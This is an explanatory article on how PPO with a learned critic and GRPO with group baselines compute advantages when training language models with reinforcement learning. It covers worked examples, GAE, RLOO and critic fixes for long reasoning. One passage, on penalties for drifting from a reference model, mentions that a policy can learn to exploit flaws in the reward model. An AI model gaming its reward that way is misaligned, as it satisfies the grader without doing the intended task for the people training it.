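# Learned critics versus group baselines in reinforcement learning for language models

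## What is an advantage, and why does training use one?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers, for example to follow instructions or to work through long problems in mathematics and programming. The model writes answers to a question, a grader scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. A raw score is a poor guide to this update because full marks mean much more on a question the model nearly always gets wrong than on one it nearly always gets right. The advantage corrects for this by measuring how much better or worse an answer, or a single word in it, did than expected.

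The two best-known methods obtain that number differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) normally trains a second neural network, the critic, to predict the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic and compares several answers to the same question.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this as a decision process in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The state $s_t$ at step $t$ is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model itself, with weights $\theta$, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The model draws a token $a_t$ from those probabilities and adds it to the text to form the next state. A response is one complete answer, including its reasoning.

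The reward usually arrives only at the end of a response. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, the main reward for a mathematics problem depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on the reasoning before it. This outcome reward is a single number $R$, often 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. DeepSeek allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, and later 65,536, so one reward could apply to tens of thousands of token choices.

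### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the expected reward $J$. For one prompt $x$, this is a sum over every response $y$ the model could write:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)$$

The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest. The reward of a given response does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities need differentiating:

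$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)$$

Nobody can add up all possible responses, so the sum has to become an average that a sample can estimate. The trick, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, works through in full, is the rule for differentiating a logarithm: $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, and therefore $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting this puts the probability back in front of each term, which makes the sum an expectation over the model's own responses. The probability of a response is also the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Together these give the policy gradient:

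$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[R\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

To compute an update, the trainer samples some responses, finds for each token the change of weights that would make that token more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. The grader can be any program, since no step differentiates the reward $R$.

With rewards of 1 and 0, this version raises the probability of every token in a correct response, including any mistakes the model recovered from, and makes no update from incorrect responses. The updates still average out to the right direction, but only over a large number of samples.

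### Why a baseline changes nothing on average

The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the expected reward, and multiply by $R-b$ instead of $R$. It looks as if this should alter what the model learns. It does not, provided the baseline does not depend on the token whose probability the update is changing. Fix a state $s$ and take the average contribution of the baseline over all possible next tokens $a$:

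$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The first step applies the logarithm rule in reverse and moves $b(s)$ outside the sum, which is allowed only because $b$ does not depend on $a$. The rest follows because the probabilities of all next tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

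Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove that a baseline can depend on any state or action from before the current choice. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, also allow outside information if it is statistically independent of the next token, given the text so far. A fixed reference solution meets this condition. The model's other responses to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it, because the model sampled them separately. The response's own later tokens and reward do not, since both can depend on that next token.

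### Why it matters anyway

Suppose a question has four one-token answers, A to D, and the policy gives each a probability of 1/4. A, B and C are acceptable and earn 1; D is wrong and earns 0. The policy's only weights are four numbers, one per answer, which a softmax (exponentiate each, then divide by the total) turns into probabilities. Making A more likely means adding 0.75 to A's number and subtracting 0.25 from each of the others. The baseline is the expected reward, 0.75.

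| Sampled answer | Update to A, B, C, D with no baseline | Update to A, B, C, D with baseline 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A (reward 1) | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +0.1875, −0.0625, −0.0625, −0.0625 |
| D (reward 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +0.1875, +0.1875, +0.1875, −0.5625 |
| Average over all four answers | +0.0625, +0.0625, +0.0625, −0.1875 | +0.0625, +0.0625, +0.0625, −0.1875 |

The last row is the same in both columns, as the proof requires, but the single updates that average to it are very different. Without a baseline, drawing A makes A much more likely and makes B and C less likely, although they are just as good, and only later draws of B and C correct this. Drawing D, the one informative event, changes nothing. With the baseline, drawing A, B or C causes a small update because success was expected, and drawing D causes a large one because failure was surprising. The expected squared distance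 between a single update and the average falls from about 0.516 to 0.094, so training without a baseline would need 5.5 times as many samples for the same precision.

The expected reward is not always the best number to subtract. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes it as the standard near-optimal choice, but subtracting it can be worse than subtracting nothing. If a question had just two answers, with the correct one at a probability of 0.8, subtracting the expected reward of 0.8 would give the updates nine times the variance of subtracting nothing, because the rare wrong answer has a gradient four times as long as the correct one. The exact optimum is the average reward weighted by squared gradient length, which is 0.2 in this example. PPO and GRPO are both designed to subtract the plain expected reward, which is far easier to estimate.

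### Value, critic and advantage

As the policy writes a response, the expected reward rises after a promising first step and falls after a mistake. The value function $V(s_t)$ is the expected final reward from the state $s_t$ if the current policy writes the rest of the response. When a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the value at the prompt equals the success rate $p$, the probability that the policy answers this prompt correctly.

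Let $Q(s_t,a_t)$ be the expected final reward once the model has chosen token $a_t$. The advantage of the token is the difference:

$$A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$$

Suppose the model is halfway through a proof and equally likely to choose either of two next tokens. It succeeds 90% of the time after the first and 30% of the time after the second. The value before the choice is the average success rate, 0.6, so the advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. Schulman and colleagues noted in 2015 that multiplying each token's gradient term by its true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible.

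No one knows the true advantage, so every method works with an estimate, written $\hat A_t$. The simplest estimate is $R-V(s_t)$, the actual reward minus the value. For the better of the two tokens, this is +0.4 when the response succeeds, which happens nine times out of ten, and −0.6 when a later mistake makes it fail. The average is +0.3, which equals the true advantage.

The value is also unknown. A critic is a network trained to predict it, usually by regression on the rewards that responses received. For language models, the critic is typically a copy of the model that outputs one number instead of token probabilities, as Venkatraman and colleagues describe. It can make a separate prediction at every token. GRPO instead uses the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. This mean estimates the value only at the prompt, so every token in a response shares the same advantage.

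### Bias and variance

An estimate of the gradient can go wrong in two ways. Variance is the scatter of estimates around their own average, from the luck of which responses the model happened to sample. Bias is the gap between that average and the true gradient. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write the expected squared error of an estimate $\hat g_B$ from $B$ responses as

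$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g_B-g\rVert^2=\lVert\text{bias}\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $\sigma^2$ the variance for a single response. More samples shrink the second term and leave the first alone. This is why Schulman and colleagues called bias "more pernicious" in 2015: even unlimited data may not rescue a biased method from a poor solution. Variance is hardly a minor matter for language models, though. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the gradient for each token has a bounded average squared length, Wei and colleagues show that the upper bound on $\sigma^2$ for the plain policy gradient grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

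A critic can affect both the bias and the variance of the advantage estimate. Used only as a baseline, it adds no bias however bad its predictions are, as proved above, though bad predictions leave more noise. Bootstrapping can add bias because it replaces the actual final reward with the critic's later predictions. In the example from the proof, suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.6 before the choice but predicts 0.7 after the better token, where the true value is 0.9. The bootstrapped estimate of that token's advantage is then always 0.1 instead of 0.3, so it has no variance but a constant error of 0.2. The estimate from actual rewards has no bias and a variance of 0.09. Averaged over $B$ samples, its expected squared error is $0.09/B$, compared with a constant 0.04 for the bootstrapped estimate. The bootstrapped estimate is therefore more accurate with one or two samples, and the unbiased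 one is more accurate with three or more. PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how much it bootstraps.

### One objective for any advantage

The derivation assumes that the responses came from the very policy that is now changing. Sampling is expensive, so in practice developers often take several update steps on one batch, and by the second step the assumption is already false. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to keep such reuse safe. It tracks how far each token's probability has moved since sampling, through the ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$, and maximizes

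$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\bar\rho_t\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\bar\rho_t$ is the clipped ratio, which equals $\rho_t$ when $\rho_t$ is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ and otherwise equals the nearer limit. At the first step every ratio is 1, so the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with $\hat A_t$ as the multiplier. In later steps, with $\epsilon=0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.10 stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the correction applies in full. The 2017 paper reports average scores on seven simulated robot tasks of 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

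This formula doesn't specify how to compute $\hat A_t$. The 2017 paper describes it only as "an estimator of the advantage function" and notes that most ways of computing one use a learned value function. GRPO keeps the clipped objective and computes $\hat A_t$ from the group. The main difference between PPO and GRPO is therefore how they estimate the advantage, although published implementations often differ in other details. Wei and colleagues isolate this difference by training both methods with the same policy objective.

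### From critics to groups and back

Early training from human feedback typically used PPO with a critic, and a reward model trained to imitate human preferences scored the responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes a reward model with 6 billion parameters that was also a suitable starting point for the critic. A version with 175 billion was less stable to train and would have required much more computation. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, and used it again in 2025 for the models in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampling 16 answers per question. One of these models, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers then largely abandoned critics, citing memory use, simplicity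 and unreliable value estimates. Critics began to return in 2025 with methods such as VAPO. In August 2026, Qi, Zhou and Lee reported in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that a carefully designed critic matched or beat a group baseline on mathematics with just one response per prompt. That November, Wei and colleagues concluded from more than 1,200 training runs that neither approach is better everywhere.

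## How do PPO and GRPO each compute the advantage?

Suppose the current policy solves a mathematics problem a quarter of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. PPO can compute advantages from a single response to this problem, while GRPO needs several.

Suppose the policy writes a correct response of five tokens. Real responses are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same. Before each token, the critic reads the text so far and makes a prediction:

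| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The second token raises the prediction from 0.30 to 0.70, as might happen when the model chooses the right method. The third token is a small detour that lowers it to 0.65. We assume for now that all five predictions are accurate.

### The one-step residual

PPO starts from the change in the prediction across each token, plus any reward that arrives with that token. This quantity is the one-step residual:

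$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward after token $t$, which is 0 for the first four tokens and 1 for the fifth. The response ends after the fifth token, so $V(s_6)$ is 0. The residuals are 0.05, 0.40, −0.05, 0.25 and 0.10. They add up to 0.75, the gap between the initial prediction of 0.25 and the actual reward of 1.

When a language model adds a given token to a given text, the new text is always the same, whereas a robot can take the same action twice and end up in different places. As Lambert points out, the expected reward after choosing a token is therefore the reward for that token plus the value of the next state. If the critic is exact, the residual equals the true advantage, with no noise.

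The general formula also multiplies $V(s_{t+1})$ by a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes distant rewards count for less. Language-model training commonly uses $\gamma=1$. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that a lower value would penalize long responses relative to short ones. With $\gamma=0.999$, a reward of 1 at the end of a 5,000-token response would be worth less than 0.007 at the first token.

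### Generalized advantage estimation

No critic is exact, so PPO needs a way to rely on it less. Instead of looking one token ahead, the trainer can look $k$ tokens ahead, add up the rewards on the way, and use the critic's prediction only from there on. For the first token of the example, this gives five possible estimates:

| Tokens ahead, $k$ | Calculation | Estimated advantage of token 1 |
|---|---|---|
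| 1 | 0.30 − 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.70 − 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.65 − 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.90 − 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1 − 0.25 | 0.75 |

The first four bootstrap, and the last one uses the actual reward. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analyzed in 2015, is a weighted average of all of them. If $D$ is the number of tokens left, including the current one, and $\hat A_t^{(k)}$ is the estimate from looking $k$ tokens ahead, then in the form that Wei and colleagues give for responses of finite length,

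$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=1}^{D}w_k\,\hat A_t^{(k)},\quad\text{with weights }w_k=(1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{k-1}\text{ for }k<D\text{ and }w_D=\lambda^{D-1}$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the five weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, and the advantage of the first token is 0.275.

Nobody computes all these estimates in practice, because the average has a much shorter form. Each $\hat A_t^{(k)}$ is the sum of the first $k$ residuals: the predictions in between appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancel. The residual $\delta_{t+l}$ therefore appears in every estimate that looks more than $l$ tokens ahead, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. This gives

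$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{D-1}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}\qquad\text{or, working backwards,}\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\hat A_{t+1}$$

A trainer computes the advantages in one pass from the last token to the first. The last token's advantage is its residual. With $\lambda=0.5$, the fifth and last token gets 0.10, the fourth gets 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30, and the same calculation gives the advantages of the earlier tokens.

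| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.681 | 0.664 | 0.278 | 0.345 | 0.10 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

At $\lambda=0$, each advantage is a single residual. At $\lambda=1$, all later residuals count in full, and the cancellation leaves only the actual reward and the current prediction:

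$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{D-1}\delta_{t+l}=R-V(s_t)$$

When $\lambda = 1$, the critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors cannot bias the update. Schulman and colleagues show that any $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias unless the critic is accurate.

At $\lambda=0$, the detour at the third token has an advantage of −0.05, so the update makes it less likely even though the response was correct. At $\lambda=1$ its advantage is +0.30, so the update makes it more likely. No token of a correct response can have a negative advantage at $\lambda=1$ as long as the critic's predictions stay at or below 1. Responses that take the same detour and fail offset this increase, because their advantage at that token is 0 − 0.70 = −0.70. The policy succeeds 65% of the time after the detour, so the average advantage at $\lambda=1$ is 0.65 × 0.30 − 0.35 × 0.70 = −0.05, which $\lambda=0$ gives from a single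 response. The advantages at $\lambda=1$ are unbiased, but training needs many samples for them to average out to this value.

Even at $\lambda=1$, tokens in the same response receive different advantages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, note that the gap between two neighboring tokens equals the change in the critic's prediction:

$$\hat A_t-\hat A_{t+1}=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The second token, which raised the prediction by 0.40, gets an advantage 0.40 larger than the third token's. The detour's advantage is 0.05 smaller than that of the token after it.

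For a given $\lambda$, the advantage estimate depends more on the critic when the response is longer. The actual reward has a weight of $\lambda^{D-1}$, where $D$ is the number of tokens left, including the current one. With $\lambda=0.95$, that weight is 0.81 at the first of five tokens but only 0.006 at a token with 100 more to follow, so long responses are sensitive to critic errors.

A higher $\lambda$ worked better for language models in two experiments. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained models based on Llama-7B on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at 1 and fell with each lower value. They argue that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so its gradients are less noisy than those of a policy that starts from random weights, and accepting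 bias to reduce noise further has little benefit. DeepSeek ran a similar test on competition mathematics, described in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda=0.95$, the default in most open-source implementations, but nearly matched it at $\lambda=1$. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open project that trained reasoning models with PPO, also set $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 1.

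### How the critic learns

The critic trains alongside the policy, on the same responses. Its loss is the average squared difference between its prediction and a target:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat V_t\right)^2\right]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights. The target $\hat V_t$ is the GAE advantage plus the prediction the critic made before the update. Wei and colleagues allow this calculation its own setting, $\lambda_V$, separate from the $\lambda$ that the policy's advantages use. With $\lambda_V=1$, the target at every token is simply the final reward. In the example all five targets are 1, the errors are 0.75, 0.70, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.10, and the average squared error is 0.255. These errors are also the policy's advantages at $\lambda=1$. The same surprise makes the tokens more likely and raises the critic's predictions, so that a similar success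 will be less surprising next time.

It may seem odd to train the critic toward 1 at the first token when the right prediction there is 0.25. The other responses to the problem resolve this, since three quarters of them have a target of 0. If the critic predicts $v$ at the prompt, and a fraction $p$ of responses succeed, its expected loss is

$$p\,(v-1)^2+(1-p)\,v^2$$

which is smallest at $v=p$. The same holds at every later point, with $p$ replaced by the success rate from there. The difficulty is that the policy rarely writes the same long text twice. For most points in a response the critic has only one target to learn from, a 0 or a 1, and has to infer the probability from similar texts.

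A lower $\lambda_V$ gives less noisy targets but builds the critic's errors into them. At $\lambda_V=0$ the five targets would be 0.30, 0.70, 0.65, 0.90 and 1. Only the last one contains the actual reward, and information about success would spread back through the response one token per update.

Wang and colleagues average the critic's loss over all tokens in the batch, which gives long responses more influence, whereas Lambert's example code averages within each response first. Lambert's code also includes an optional limit similar to PPO's clipped ratio. It computes the loss once with the new prediction and once with that prediction clipped to within, say, 0.2 of the old one, then keeps the larger loss.

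### Where a penalty for drifting enters

In training on human preferences, the critic often has to predict more than the final score. Developers usually want the policy to stay near a reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning, because otherwise it can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the standard approach for PPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token:

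$$r_t=r_t^{\text{score}}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The score is zero until the last token, but the penalty applies at every token. With $\beta=0.04$, a token that is twice as likely under the current policy as under the reference model incurs a penalty of 0.028. The penalties enter the advantages through the residuals, and the critic has to predict the final score minus all remaining penalties.

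GRPO adds a penalty for distance from the reference model directly to the loss, leaving the advantage unchanged. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a reason to prefer this for long reasoning, which is that PPO's penalties add up over a response and may discourage length. This difference in placement is not essential to either method, and Lambert notes that many developers now train reasoning models without a penalty. The example here also omits the penalty.

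### GRPO's calculation

For GRPO, the policy answers the same problem eight times, and two of the answers are correct. Write $r_1,\dots,r_G$ for the rewards of the $G$ responses. *DeepSeekMath* defines the advantage of token $t$ in response $i$ as

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With two of the eight responses correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard deviation for $k$ correct responses out of $G$ as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{12}/8$, or 0.433. Each token in the two correct responses gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each token in the six incorrect ones gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

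Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the two correct responses each have an advantage of 0.75 and the six incorrect ones each have −0.25. In both versions, the group's advantages add up to zero, and a group with identical rewards contributes nothing to training. The standard deviation varies from problem to problem, so dividing by it changes how much each problem contributes.

The original GRPO loss also averages the token terms within each response before averaging over the group. This division by response length is not part of the advantage, but it too changes how much weight a token receives.

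In GRPO, all tokens in a response share one advantage when the response gets a single reward. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that needs a second model to score each reasoning step. The trainer normalizes the step scores across the group, then computes each token's advantage by summing the normalized scores from its step onward. Tokens at different steps can therefore get different advantages without a critic.

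### Subtracting the group mean is RLOO

The group mean is not quite a valid baseline, because one of the eight rewards in it belongs to the very response under evaluation and so depends on that response's tokens. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, avoids the problem by averaging only the other responses:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-b_i,\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

REINFORCE is the traditional name for the plain policy gradient. Kool, van Hoof and Welling introduced the leave-one-out version, RLOO, in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), and used a related method to train a model that predicts short routes through a set of cities. Ahmadian and colleagues applied RLOO to language models in 2024.

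For a correct response in the example, one of the other seven is correct, so the baseline is 1/7 and the advantage is 6/7, or about 0.857. For an incorrect response, two of the other seven are correct, so the baseline is 2/7 and the advantage is −2/7, or about −0.286. Both advantages are 8/7 times what subtracting the group mean gives.

This ratio is the same for any rewards, as Bay and Yearick prove in two lines. The sum of all rewards is the response's own reward plus the sum of the others, and the sum of the others is $(G-1)b_i$. The group mean is therefore

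$$\bar r=\frac{r_i+(G-1)\,b_i}{G}$$

Subtracting this from $r_i$ gives

$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G\,r_i-r_i-(G-1)\,b_i}{G}=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i)$$

Including a response's own reward in the baseline just scales every advantage by $(G-1)/G$, which is 0.5 for a group of two, 0.875 for eight and 0.984 for 64. A higher learning rate cancels this if every problem has the same group size. Otherwise, problems with larger groups get a little more weight.

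No learning rate can cancel GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the divisor differs between groups and depends on the rewards themselves. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) classify the gradients from RLOO and PPO at $\lambda=1$ as unbiased, the gradient from subtracting only the group mean as proportional to an unbiased one, and the full GRPO gradient as biased. This classification applies to the first update on a batch, before PPO's clipping has any effect.

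### One number or one per token

The results for a correct response can now stand side by side:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\lambda=1$ | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| PPO, $\lambda=0$ | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

GRPO's larger numbers mean little by themselves, because PPO implementations often rescale advantages too. Wei and colleagues normalize PPO's advantages over each batch, which applies the same scale to every problem in the batch, while GRPO's division scales each problem separately.

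At the first token, PPO with $\lambda=1$ and Dr. GRPO agree on 0.75 because both subtract an estimate of the same quantity, the success rate at the prompt. The example makes the two estimates equal, but in practice a critic has errors and a small group's success rate varies by chance. With a true success rate of 0.25, exactly two of eight responses are correct only 31% of the time. This variation raises the variance of an RLOO advantage from $p(1-p)$, its value with a perfectly known baseline, to $p(1-p)\,G/(G-1)$, where $p$ is the true success rate and $G$ is the group size. The increase is only 14% with eight responses and under 2% with 64.

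The methods differ after the first token because PPO compares the reward with the critic's prediction at the current token, while GRPO still compares it with the success rate at the prompt. By the fifth token, success is already 90% likely, so PPO at $\lambda=1$ gives that token an advantage of 0.10, while Dr. GRPO still gives it 0.75.

Over enough samples, the two methods push the policy in the same direction, because the success rate at the prompt is a valid baseline for the fifth token too. The group baseline is noisier, however. From the state before the fifth token, the policy succeeds nine times in ten. With the group baseline of 0.25, whatever token it chooses gets an advantage of +0.75 nine times out of ten and −0.25 otherwise, for a mean square of 0.51. With the critic's baseline of 0.90, the advantages are +0.10 and −0.90, and the mean square is 0.09. The group baseline gives nearly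 every choice at this point a large positive advantage, and only averaging over many responses removes the effect.

Failed responses show the value of finer credit more clearly. Suppose a three-token response starts well but makes a fatal mistake at the second token, so that accurate predictions before each token are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. At $\lambda=1$ the advantages are −0.25, −0.70 and −0.05, so the mistake gets the largest penalty. At $\lambda=0$ they are +0.45, −0.65 and −0.05, so the good first token is reinforced even though the response failed. Dr. GRPO gives all three tokens an advantage of −0.25.

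Changes this large occur in real responses. Wang and colleagues estimated success rates by sampling many continuations from different points in a model's answers to mathematics problems. The estimated rate fell by 0.992 after a false claim that an equation had only one solution, and rose by 0.430 after a correct step in a counting problem. A group baseline cannot separate such steps from the rest of the response. But the prediction of the ordinary PPO critic in the same study rose by 0.036 after the false claim.

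So the benefit of a critic depends on how accurate its predictions are at tokens after the prompt. If it predicted 0.25 at every token, PPO at $\lambda=1$ would give the same advantages as Dr. GRPO. At any later token, a prediction further from the true value than 0.25 is would make the advantages noisier than GRPO's. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that good predictions are especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

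Ahmadian and colleagues question whether the finer credit is needed. Only complete responses receive a real score, so they treat the whole response as a single action and the prompt as the only state. In their experiments on dialogue and summaries, RLOO did better than PPO with every dataset and model they tried. This supports their view for preference training, where responses are fairly short. It is weaker evidence about reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens, where one reward has to cover far more choices.

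### What each method costs

PPO needs a second network, the critic, to compute its advantages. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and training it takes much more memory than running a fixed model because the trainer also stores a gradient and other running quantities for every weight. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory for preference training with PPO: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. GRPO removes the critic. This reduces memory use by a larger proportion when a program checks the answers and there is no penalty for drifting from the reference model, since PPO then needs two models and GRPO only one. The critic also adds computation because it processes every response once to make its predictions and again to learn from the result. It also has its own settings to tune, including its learning rate and $\lambda$.

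GRPO needs at least two responses to each prompt to compute its baseline, and in practice it uses many more. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question, with a limit of 1,024 tokens each. Long reasoning increases the number of tokens in each group. R1-Zero was trained with 16 responses of up to 32,768 tokens, which can come to more than 500,000 tokens for one question. However, the group baseline always reflects the current policy, whereas a critic must be repeatedly trained to match a policy that changes at every update.

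Each extra response also trains the policy, but sampling more responses per prompt often means each update covers fewer prompts. With a fixed budget of 4,096 responses per update, Wei and colleagues could train PPO on 4,096 different prompts with one response each, while GRPO, in groups of 16, covered 256. When repeating a prompt takes a lot of resources, or a single response takes hours, even a small group may be impractical, and PPO can still learn from one response.

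## Why did learned critics fail on long reasoning, and what repaired them?

PPO can learn from one response per prompt only if the critic's predictions are good enough, and in early 2025 they often were not. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with PPO's usual settings. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) The model's responses got shorter as soon as training began, and it ended up solving 5.6% of AIME problems, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. The researchers blamed starting the critic from a reward model and setting $\lambda$ to 0.95, both practices carried over from earlier work.

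### A critic that starts with the wrong task

A reward model learns to score finished responses, while a critic must predict from an unfinished response what reward the finished one will get. Developers often used a copy of the reward model as the first critic because the tasks seemed similar. Yuan and colleagues found that such a copy gives lower scores to less complete text, so its predictions rise along a response even when the chance of success stays the same. Each rise is a positive residual. GAE sums the residuals from a token onward, so it inflates the advantages of the earliest tokens most. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to this bias toward early tokens.

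Low predictions for unfinished text can make training favor an early guess over further reasoning. Suppose a model partway through a problem could guess now and be right 30% of the time, or reason for another 1,000 tokens and be right 50% of the time. The critic predicts only 0.2 for the unfinished text, and if the model continues, the predictions rise evenly to 0.5 over the next 1,000 tokens. Guessing ends the response, so its average advantage is 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1. If the model continues, each token has a residual of 0.0003. At $\lambda=0.95$ the weights on these residuals add up to 20, so the advantage of continuing is only about +0.006, and the update favors guessing. At $\lambda=1$ the advantage of continuing would be 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, and the update would favor continuing, which is the better choice.

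VC-PPO, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, pretrains the critic to remove this bias. Before updating the policy, VC-PPO samples responses from it and trains the critic to predict their actual rewards. The critic's loss first fell quickly, as its predictions moved into the right range, and then slowly, as it learned which tokens help. With a pretrained critic, the responses no longer collapsed. After 100 steps of policy training, the models with 50, 100 and 150 steps of critic pretraining scored 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% on AIME. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining overfitted the critic.

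*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes pretraining further for training on human preferences. Its method skips the reward model, trains a value model directly on the preference data, and then freezes that model as the critic. This cut memory use by 30–40%, and results matched or beat those of standard methods. The paper's argument assumes that no new feedback arrives during training. In mathematics, a program grades every new response, and a frozen critic would not learn from that useful feedback.

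### A final reward that fades with distance

The usual $\lambda$ causes a separate problem on long responses. Even at $\lambda=0.99$, the final reward has a weight of only $0.99^{1000}\approx0.00004$ in the advantage of a token 1,000 tokens before the end. Nearly all the rest of that advantage comes from the critic's predictions.

The same $\lambda$ also hampers the critic's own training, because standard PPO uses it to compute the critic's targets. Suppose a critic wrongly predicts 0.8 at every point of a long response that fails. With 500 tokens to go, its target at $\lambda=0.99$ is 0.795, so the critic learns almost nothing from the failure there. The correction is large only near the end of the response and takes many updates to reach earlier tokens, while the policy keeps changing.

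VC-PPO therefore uses separate lambdas. The critic's targets use $\lambda_V=1$, which makes every target the actual final reward. The policy's advantages keep a value below 1, written $\lambda_\pi$, to reduce noise. Yuan and colleagues argue that a critic tolerates noisy targets better than a policy tolerates noisy advantages. With the critic fixed at $\lambda_V=1$, they varied only the policy's setting:

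| $\lambda_\pi$ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score | 34.3% | 41.3% | 41.9% | 29.4% |

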